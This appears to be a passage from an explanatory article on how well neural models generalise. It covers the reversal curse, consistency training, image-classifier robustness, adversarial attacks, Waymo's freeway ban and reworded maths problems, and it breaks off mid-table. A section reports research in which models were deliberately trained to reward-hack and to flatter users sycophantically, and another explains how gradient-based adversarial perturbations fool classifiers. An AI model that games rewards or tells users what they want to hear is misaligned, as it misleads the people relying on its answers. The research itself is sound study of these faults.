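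Larger models fit text better, but they did worse on some of the rules that Richardson and colleagues tested, such as the rule that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. Google's Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters did better than chance on 79.7% of such items, while the version with 12 billion did so on 45.2%. On chains of two facts, the share fell from 81.0% to 40.4%, and Llama and Qwen models showed the same trend. The larger models tended to give "dog" a higher probability than "mammal", while the smallest did the opposite. People probably write "dog" more often in that position, so the larger models may just be better at predicting text. A model can also pass the test without knowing the facts, because "if P, then Q" fails only when P is true and Q is false. A model that gives P a low probability therefore passes whatever probability it gives Q. Richardson and colleagues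 warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

Pres and colleagues want to combine consistency rules with the ordinary objective, because the rules may be too weak a signal to train a model on their own. In logical terms, the ordinary objective requires every word of a text to be a valid continuation. For a text of n words, only one of the 2ⁿ ways of assigning true or false to those n claims meets this requirement, so it carries n bits of information. A consistency rule such as "If P, then Q" holds in three cases out of four and carries only 0.415 bits. Consistency rules also have trivial solutions, since a model that declines every question never contradicts itself.

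### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to draw a conclusion without contradicting itself. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) separates two requirements. A model should not rate incompatible statements as probable, and if it rates a statement as probable, it should do the same for whatever follows from it. The best-known violation of the second requirement is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer with A when asked about B.

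In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then trained GPT-3 further on short documents about these people. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it came after. Documents about a third group used both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases.

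When the questions followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names, though descriptions are harder to match word for word. When the questions reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, and the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Using larger models, more documents or a different model family, Llama, made no difference.

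When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in GPT-3's prompt in one order and asked for it in the other, every version of the model except the smallest scored 100%. Those versions could reverse a sentence, so the failure concerned what training had stored in the weights.

They also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

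The cause lies in the order of prediction. Models such as GPT-3 work from left to right and calculate the probability of a text as

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence that puts A before B trains the model to predict B from A, but never directly trains it to predict A from B. The weight update could in principle also strengthen the link from B to A, but Berglund and colleagues call it "myopic" because it depends only on the prediction of B from A. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's.

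### Teaching the other direction

The obvious remedy is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact. This gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same computing power. The model's design also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

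Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated why such methods work. They hid words in the training sentences and trained models to restore them. After this training, BERT, an older model that uses the text on both sides of a blank, scored 86.4% on questions about fictional celebrities in the untrained order, and Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, both scores fell to 0%. Even in the successful models, the internal representation of a fact stayed far from that of its reverse. The researchers take this to mean that the models had stored two separate entries rather than one fact usable in both directions.

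If so, the models had memorised the reverse facts without learning the rule that connects each fact to its reverse, and a critic of deep learning could say that the curse remains. But in two other studies, models inferred reverse facts they had never been trained on, which challenges that view.

### Is the failure inherent?

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 27 models of 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training data included all 36 facts about which members were husband and wife, parent and child, or siblings. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about mothers and fathers, which a model could work out from the other 24. For example, if Cory is Tracy's son, Tracy is one of Cory's parents.

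All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Their success on the missing facts depended partly on weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, which discourages memorising. Below a weight decay of 1.0, every model did badly. At higher settings, some models still failed, while others that differed only in their random starting conditions were almost always right.

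Kim and colleagues found an explanation in the middle layers of a successful model. There they could represent each relation by a square table of numbers, M, and test whether the relation holds between a subject s and an object o by calculating

score = sᵀ M o

where s and o are the lists of numbers that represent the two people. This form is called bilinear. It makes reversal easy, because flipping the table across its diagonal swaps the roles of s and o, and the flipped table for "husband" did work as a table for "wife". The method identified relations with more than 95% accuracy in the successful model, but with only about chance accuracy, one third, in a failed one. The difference also affected later changes. When the researchers edited a successful model to give a woman a new husband, it usually updated her children's father as well, whereas failed models almost never did.

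Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, started from a pre-trained model and changed only the data. They added sentences that carry no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. Their proof that this can work concerns a network with a single layer, and a simplified version with one couple conveys the idea. Imagine a table that records how strongly each name in a question points to each name as an answer. "Alice's husband is Bob" puts a 1 in the cell from Alice to Bob, and the identity sentences put a 1 in the cells from each name to itself:

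| | To Alice | To Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 1 | 1 |
| From Bob | ? | 1 |

No training sentence fills the last cell, but this kind of training tends towards the simplest table that fits the data. Simplicity here means a low nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows are multiples of one another. The norm is 2 if the missing cell is 1 and about 2.24 if it is 0, so training tends to fill in 1, which is the link from Bob back to Alice. Without the identity sentences, the simplest table leaves the cell at 0. The proof also assumes that the network represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, so it assumes from the start that one relation reverses the other.

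In a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the recipe raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to about 50%. Its success depended on the wording and on the length of the names. With the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob, so Ma and colleagues had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. Accuracy reached nearly 100% when the names were single tokens (the units of text a model processes), but only 10% when they were three tokens long.

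These results refute the claim that every left-to-right network must suffer from the curse. Kim and colleagues' successful models are ordinary left-to-right networks, and they apply the reverse rule without a separate symbolic component. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that ordinary training does not reliably teach a model the reverse of a fact that appears in only one order in its training data. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models with ordinary next-word prediction on most facts in both orders, the models still scored near zero on the reverses held out of training. It is also unclear how common the bilinear structure is in large commercial models, which learn from far messier text. Such text often states well-known facts in both orders, which hides the problem, so the curse should matter most for obscure facts.

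### Four ways to make answers agree

Akyürek and colleagues apply group scoring of answers to facts in general. From a seed document, they have the model write statements that the document implies or contradicts, then train the model on a consistent set of these statements. The method needs few labelled examples, but developers have to generate and check the extra text, and it doesn't guarantee consistency on questions outside the training groups. Pres and colleagues hope that training for consistency would generalize to new questions, as training to follow instructions did, but they don't test this. They also concede that enforced consistency could make a model too rigid for tasks where the right answer depends on context.

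Reasoning before answering requires no further training if the model already has a reasoning mode. It sharply raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on CRTBench, though Potash found no added benefit from longer reasoning. The user pays for the extra text with every answer and gets no guarantee that the answers will be consistent. Reasoning also helps only to a limited extent with the reversal curse. GPT-3 could reverse a fact given in its prompt, but a model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son must generate the name Tom Cruise before it can check who his mother is.

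A third approach corrects the model's answers without changing the model. Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, stored a model's answers in a separate memory. An early draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes how a solver, a program that searches for a combination of answers satisfying given constraints, flipped stored answers that clashed badly with others. The system then asked the model the same questions again, with related answers in the prompt. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues (2022) present in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, uses a second network to judge which answers support or contradict each other, and a solver to choose among them.

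A solver offers the strongest guarantee of the four approaches. If it treats the rules as strict and they can all hold at once, the answers it returns will obey them. The systems of 2021 and 2022 instead weighed the rules against the model's confidence, so their answers could still break a rule. In either case the guarantee covers only the answers and rules the solver receives, and it means little if the second network misjudges how two answers are related. Mitchell and colleagues note that ConCoRD adds computation to every use, and that the best network for judging these relations varied from one subject to another for no obvious reason.

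Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, moved the logic into training. They had found that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Their method takes a list of facts and logical rules and calculates the probability that each rule holds, much as De Smet and De Raedt did for the mathematics department. It then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of that probability, which is called a semantic loss.

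In one of their examples, the rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Suppose the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.3. The rule then holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and the loss is −ln 0.37 = 0.99. Raising the second probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09.

Calanzone and colleagues report that models trained this way outperformed models with external solvers and, when training facts were few, were more accurate and consistent than models trained on the facts alone. Someone still has to supply the rules, and calculating the loss can be very slow for complicated ones, though it took about 2.5 milliseconds per rule on the BeliefBank data. The finished model needs less computation because it runs without a solver, but it loses the solver's guarantee, since a training penalty only makes violations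 less likely.

### Consistently wrong

The model can also satisfy the daffodil rule by getting a fact wrong. If it lowers the probability that a daffodil is a flower from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.07, which is even lower than before. Calanzone and colleagues guard against this by training on known facts together with the rules, but the facts have to be right. In one of Akyürek and colleagues' examples, the model takes the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom and derives that the UK is famous for country music. Training on both statements would make the model more consistent but less accurate.

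Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how often consistency training reinforces a fault. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured each fault before and after. One fault was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Another was sycophancy, which they tested by having users propose wrong answers to arithmetic problems, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

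Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy. One method trains a model to process a question containing a misleading hint as it would without the hint. On average, this cut the rate of reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 18.8. Across methods, 63% of training runs reduced reward hacking and 25% reduced sycophancy.

Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency increased sycophancy but reduced reward hacking because sycophancy was the more stable fault. The sycophantic models gave much the same praise and agreement whatever the question, so the training reinforced it, while reward hacking took many forms. In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on their own answers without selecting for consistency. Reward hacking still fell, by 7.1 points, and sycophancy barely changed. Selecting for consistency may therefore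 explain the rise in sycophancy, but much of the fall in reward hacking probably had another cause.

The harm also depended on the model's earlier training. In Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the pre-trained models but hardly changed in those Meta had already trained as assistants. Other researchers have used similar methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral questions were already mostly sound. Africa and Mani advise developers to remove stable faults such as sycophancy before training for consistency, and to retest the model afterwards.

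## Do image classifiers fail when the images change?

An image classifier is a neural network that labels what a picture shows, and it is robust if it stays accurate when the pictures change. Some changes arise naturally, such as when fog dims a street or someone draws a dog instead of photographing it. Others are made by an attacker, who chooses the small alteration that does the most damage. Classifiers trained on broad data are much more robust to natural changes than 2019 classifiers were, though they still lose accuracy. An attacker can cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. Training a classifier against attacks protects it only partly and usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

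### Cows on grass

Suppose 95% of the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A network could learn to tell the animals apart by their shape or by the colour of the ground. Colour is easier to learn, and the network can memorise the few exceptions. The colour rule gets about 95% of new photographs from the same source right, so an ordinary test barely reveals the problem. But the rule misclassifies every photograph of a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

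Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right label in the training data but isn't what makes the label right. To expose a shortcut, researchers need pictures for which the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different labels, just as Marcus needed odd numbers in his 1997 experiment.

### ImageNet and its variants

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and from test sets that researchers later built around it. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R contains "renditions" such as paintings, cartoons and toys. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, misclassified. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog or heavy compression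 to the original test photographs.

ImageNet-V2 gave the most surprising result, because its pictures were supposed to be the same kind as those in the original ImageNet test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built it in 2019, and existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the old test. The best classifiers on the old test were still the best on the new one, so developers had probably not just tuned their models to the old test. Part of the drop may have come from slightly harder photographs.

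A raw drop in accuracy is hard to interpret, since a model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on unusual ones too. Researchers therefore use effective robustness, which compares a model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = A(shifted) − β(A(ordinary))

where A is accuracy and β is a curve, fitted to many ordinary models, that predicts accuracy on the shifted pictures from accuracy on the ordinary test.

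CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scored far above the curve. It has two networks, trained together on 400 million images with their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the label whose list is most similar to the image's, so it can classify ImageNet photographs without having trained on ImageNet. OpenAI compared its best version with ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Both scored 76.2% on the ordinary test, but on sketches ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%. If ResNet-101 is typical of ordinary models at that level, β(76.2) is 25.2, and CLIP's effective robustness on sketches is 60.2 − 25.2 = 35 points. On ImageNet-V2, ResNet-101 scored 64.3% and CLIP 70.1%, so by the same calculation CLIP's effective robustness is only 5.8 points.

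The result depends on which ordinary test is used. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* that the training data and the reference data both affect the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. ImageNet photographs closely resemble what ResNet-101 trained on, whereas CLIP trained on pictures from across the web. The 35 points may partly reflect how many drawings the web contains.

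### Narrow training undoes the gain

Developers often train CLIP further on ImageNet to improve its accuracy there. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports how this affects a mid-sized version of CLIP on the other test sets. The last column shows results for WISE-FT, a method that averages the network's weights from before and after the extra training.

| Test set | CLIP as released | After training on ImageNet | Weights averaged (WISE-FT) |
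|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% |

CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 categories, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. But the comparison across each row is fair. Extra training raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 13.5 on ImageNet-A. Effective robustness fell even more, because β rises with ordinary accuracy. Averaging the weights recovered most of the loss.

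The network has the same layers and number of weights in all three columns, so the differences come from training. This is evidence against the claim that neural networks are inherently fragile in this way, but it also shows that a developer who looks only at the ordinary test can easily make a model more fragile.

### Are the new pictures really new?

CLIP keeps most of its advantage on shifted images even when its training data contain no close matches to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested a strong form of the objection that CLIP generalises no better than its predecessors and has merely trained on the sketches and cartoons that were new to them. The researchers removed from the training data every image that resembled a test set more closely than ImageNet's own images do, and trained new models on the rest.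 These models lost little accuracy and still did far better on the shifted tests than ImageNet-trained models of equal ordinary accuracy.

But removing the sketches closest to the test images leaves many others in the training data. In a 2024 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, several of the same researchers filtered out the whole style and trained CLIP models on natural photographs only. These models did much worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that examples of the right style account for a large part of CLIP's performance. Together, the two experiments suggest that a network can recognise a sketch of a teapot without having seen a similar one, provided it has seen many sketches. Broad data make more styles familiar, but on this evidence networks still have trouble with styles missing from their training data.

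### Blur, noise and a second photograph

Artificial distortions remain a problem for CLIP. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a mid-sized CLIP model scored 66.7% on ImageNet but averaged 25.5% on the distorted pictures of ImageNet-C. Huang and colleagues also tried more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP during use, without labels. The best raised average accuracy on the four natural test sets from 57.2% to 63.0%, but none got above 30.9% on the distorted pictures, and two fell below 5%.

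Everyday edits do less harm. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of edit, such as compression and changes of brightness, to the inputs of six models from the CLIP family and DINO v2, Meta's family of vision models. They judged the models generally non-robust because an edit could considerably change a model's internal representation of a picture. The edits had a smaller effect on the models' answers. For example, a blur like that of frosted glass cut a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%.

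The drop in accuracy can also understate how many answers a distortion changes, because some wrong answers may become right. If 10 answers in 100 become wrong and 6 others become right, accuracy falls by 4 points although the distortion has changed 16 answers. Wei and colleagues therefore track each picture individually. They tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures that researchers had rephotographed from a screen or a print, to see whether computer-made distortions could predict which pictures the classifiers would get wrong. For each picture that a classifier had got right, they averaged the probability it assigned to the correct label across distorted copies. The 20% of pictures with the lowest averages included 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. When they instead ranked the pictures by the classifier's confidence on the undistorted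 originals, the lowest 20% included 58% and 36%. A developer can therefore predict many of these failures, but not all.

The 2026 measurements show that CLIP and DINO v2, two widely used models, still have this weakness. Because these models date from 2021 and 2023, the measurements are poor evidence about the vision of the strongest assistants of 2026.

### Do machines make the same mistakes as people?

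People also misread blurred and noisy pictures, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself set machines apart. Two observers with the same accuracy may, however, go wrong on quite different pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the errors of people and vision models on an existing collection of distorted pictures in 16 categories. They first put all the distortions on one scale, according to how much trouble each gave people:

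Δ = (d − u) / s

where d and u are people's average accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures, both in log-odds, and s is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. This makes a level of blur comparable with a level of noise. Xu and colleagues then set aside the distortions at which people did no better than chance, because errors there are mostly guesses.

One of their two measures, error consistency, compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If two people each get 80% of the pictures right, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them by chance. If the actual figure is 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The other measure is how often two observers chose the same wrong label on the pictures they both got wrong.

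The models usually beat people on clear pictures, but on distorted ones no model's errors resembled people's as closely, overall, as people's errors resembled one another's. Vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently human-like. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks came closer to people than vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Under strong distortion, vision transformers came closer, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero when the blur or noise was heavy. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because convolutional networks rely more on texture, which such distortions destroy, though they can't separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training.

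The results come from only four people for each level of each distortion, and mostly from older models. Under mild distortion, several models chose the same wrong labels as people almost as often as people chose the same wrong labels as each other.

### A small push in the worst direction

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers limit the size of the alteration so that a person would hardly notice it. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, and the usual limit is

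|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number and ε is the largest change allowed. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, researchers often set ε to 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

The simplest attack takes a single step. It uses the loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, which gives for each number in the image x the direction of change that would increase the loss, and then moves every number by the full ε in that direction:

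x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, shows why this works. Take a picture of 32 × 32 pixels with three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and that a picture of a cat scores 0.5. The attack lowers each number that has a positive weight and raises each number that has a negative one, so every change pulls the score down:

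(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 = 0.96

The score drops from 0.5 to −0.46 and the answer becomes "dog". If the same changes had random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017. This is why a classifier can remain accurate under random noise but make mistakes under an attack that is no larger. To attack a deep network, the attacker computes the gradient by back-propagation. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times.

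Coping with natural changes to images does not protect a model from attack. The CLIP model in *The Geometry of Robustness* scored 0.00% on ImageNet under attack, as did all five versions with further training, including the one with averaged weights.

### What protection costs

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it to label the altered pictures correctly. One form, which Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use in their experiments, minimises

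α · L(x) + (1 − α) · L(x′)

where x is the original input, x′ is the attacked one and α sets the balance between them. They set α to 0.5. With α at 0, the network trains on attacked inputs alone.

Developers usually report such a network's accuracy on unaltered ("clean") pictures and its accuracy under attack, but neither figure shows how much accuracy the network lost by being protected. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this loss for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers that tests every model with the same four attacks. The last column of the table gives the robust models' average loss of clean accuracy compared with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture.

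| Test and limit on the attack | Robust models | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each number by 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each number by 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each number by 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

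CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories. The attack in the second row is weaker, and limits the overall size of the alteration instead of the change to each pixel value. In the first row, the attack made the most robust model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it otherwise got right. That model's accuracy on unaltered pictures was also 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. All the accuracies measured under attack are upper limits, because a better attack might cause errors that the standard ones did not.

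Exact matches were available for only 90 of the 186 models, so the averages for CIFAR-100 and the second row are based on ten or fewer models. Bunzel also gives averages that include 94 models paired only with a similar architecture, but at least one of those pairings looks wrong. He puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, which implies that the counterpart scores 95.34%, the same figure he uses for that architecture on the much easier CIFAR-10.

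Some theorists have argued that robustness must reduce accuracy, while other researchers think better training can make models both robust and accurate. The trend on ImageNet gives the second view some support. The average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and one robust model outscored an ordinary one of the same architecture by 0.4 points. However, many of the ordinary ImageNet scores Bunzel used came from models trained with older methods, which makes them easier to beat. No robust model on any of the four tests matched the best ordinary classifier.

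### Robust, but unlike people

A classifier that resists attacks ignores changes that people would also ignore, so it might categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that the two labelled differently with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

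On pictures built to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The other viewers' majority choice matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores had to average 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with whichever label a person chose, so the average alone doesn't show that they failed. But a classifier that shared people's categories could have scored about 86% while the others scored less, and none came close.

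Better evidence comes from 17 robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the choices, whereas people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The more robust of the 17 agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of real photographs. Their generated pictures lay outside that range, where the training leaves the boundary between a lion and a race car more or less to chance. The classifiers were still robust in the sense they were trained for, but that sense is much narrower than the word "robust" suggests.

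### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples fool neural networks. Gorton and Lewis list the facts that an explanation should cover. Nearly all neural networks are vulnerable, the alterations look like noise, and an attack built for one network often works on another. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but it makes a network's units easier for people to interpret.

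Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave the explanation behind the linear example in 2015. Although a deep network is not linear overall, it behaves enough like a linear classifier near any one picture that thousands of tiny changes can add up. The example also shows that any classifier that adds up many weak pieces of evidence can be vulnerable, even if it is not deep.

A second explanation is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues supported it with an experiment in 2019. They altered pictures so that a network mistook them for another category, then labelled them with that category. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as dogs labelled "cat". A new network trained on them still learned to classify unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must have carried useful information about the categories. On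 this view, an adversarial example resembles a shortcut, because the network has found a rule that works on the data and the attacker changes only the part of the picture that the rule uses.

Gorton and Lewis favour a third explanation, superposition. A network often represents more features than it has units, so the features share units and overlap slightly. If the feature for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, activating one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "cat", but activating all 50 by that much adds 0.5. Ordinary pictures contain few features at once, so the overlap rarely causes errors, but an attacker can activate many features together.

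To test the idea, they trained small networks to squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, apart from one dip, and adversarial training made networks pack in fewer. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced this packing, and only indirectly. They trained a second network to describe ResNet-18's internal activity as a combination of a few features, and its descriptions were more accurate for versions that had undergone adversarial training. This is consistent with a fall in superposition, but nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a real classifier and measure the effect on its robustness.

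The three explanations are compatible, since the overlapping features may be the patterns that people can't see, and their small effects add up as in the linear example. None of them proves that every possible network must be vulnerable. They also provide little evidence about whether people are immune. Reznik and colleagues mention the suggestion that each person's vision has its own weak spots, which are hard to find because researchers can't readily aim an attack at one individual. Symbolic reasoning wouldn't automatically help either. If the network mislabels an image, a program that reasons from its labels starts from the wrong one unless a rule excludes it.

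### Waymo at the construction closure

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how a system can do well on average and badly in an unusual situation. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An outside study by the road safety institute IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that, per mile, Waymo's cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police.

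On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in other states but kept its cars running on city streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that this was Waymo's second such pause of the year.

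The crash figures and the ban do not conflict. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how its cars compare with human drivers there. Even if the benchmark included freeways, a few closures among hundreds of millions of miles would barely change the figure, particularly if nobody crashed.

The evidence does not establish that the closure was one more case of a neural network failing under distribution shift. Waymo's cars combine learned models with several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, other software and remote staff, and it is unclear whether the cars failed to see the closures. Waymo had recalled 3,871 vehicles after similar incidents in April and May, including one day on which seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo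 says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the priorities were wrong, a car could have recognised the cones and still driven between them.

Waymo's June update addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. The cars near Burlingame still entered a closure. The recall report covers only the spring incidents, so the November ones may have had another cause.

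## Do language models fail when a question is reworded?

Researchers test the robustness of language models much as they test image classifiers. They change a question in ways that should not affect how to solve it, and measure how far accuracy falls. Changing the names, numbers or layout of school mathematics problems now lowers the stronger models' accuracy by only a few percentage points. Adding details meant to be irrelevant has caused much larger falls, although some of those details were arguably relevant. Recent models do worst on certain questions that have no answer, because they usually answer them anyway.

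### One problem, seven versions

The table shows the changes researchers most often make to a question, using a fruit-picking problem adapted from a 2024 test by researchers at Apple.

| Change | The problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| Names | Amira picks 44 plums on Friday, and so on | 190 |
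| Numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday and 67 on Saturday, and so on | 160 |
| Order | The problem gives Sunday's rule first and Friday's number last | 190 |
| Format | The same words appear as a list or in capitals | 190 |
| Irrelevant detail | Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| Missing information | The problem leaves out Saturday's number | None |

A model can be less accurate on an altered version of a question than on the original for at least four reasons. It may have memorised the original question and its answer, in which case its original score was too high. It may choose the right operations but make an arithmetic mistake, which is more likely with larger numbers. An irrelevant detail may distract it into adding an unnecessary step. Or it may reason badly and set up the wrong calculation even when nothing distracts it. To tell these apart, researchers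 can use unpublished questions, give the model a calculator, replace the distracting detail with neutral filler, or read the steps it wrote.

### GSM-Symbolic

The critics' best-known evidence is *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, into templates. Each template had slots for the names and numbers, a range for each slot, and conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 variants. In a separate test, they added a clause to each problem that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table gives results for six of the models.

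| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
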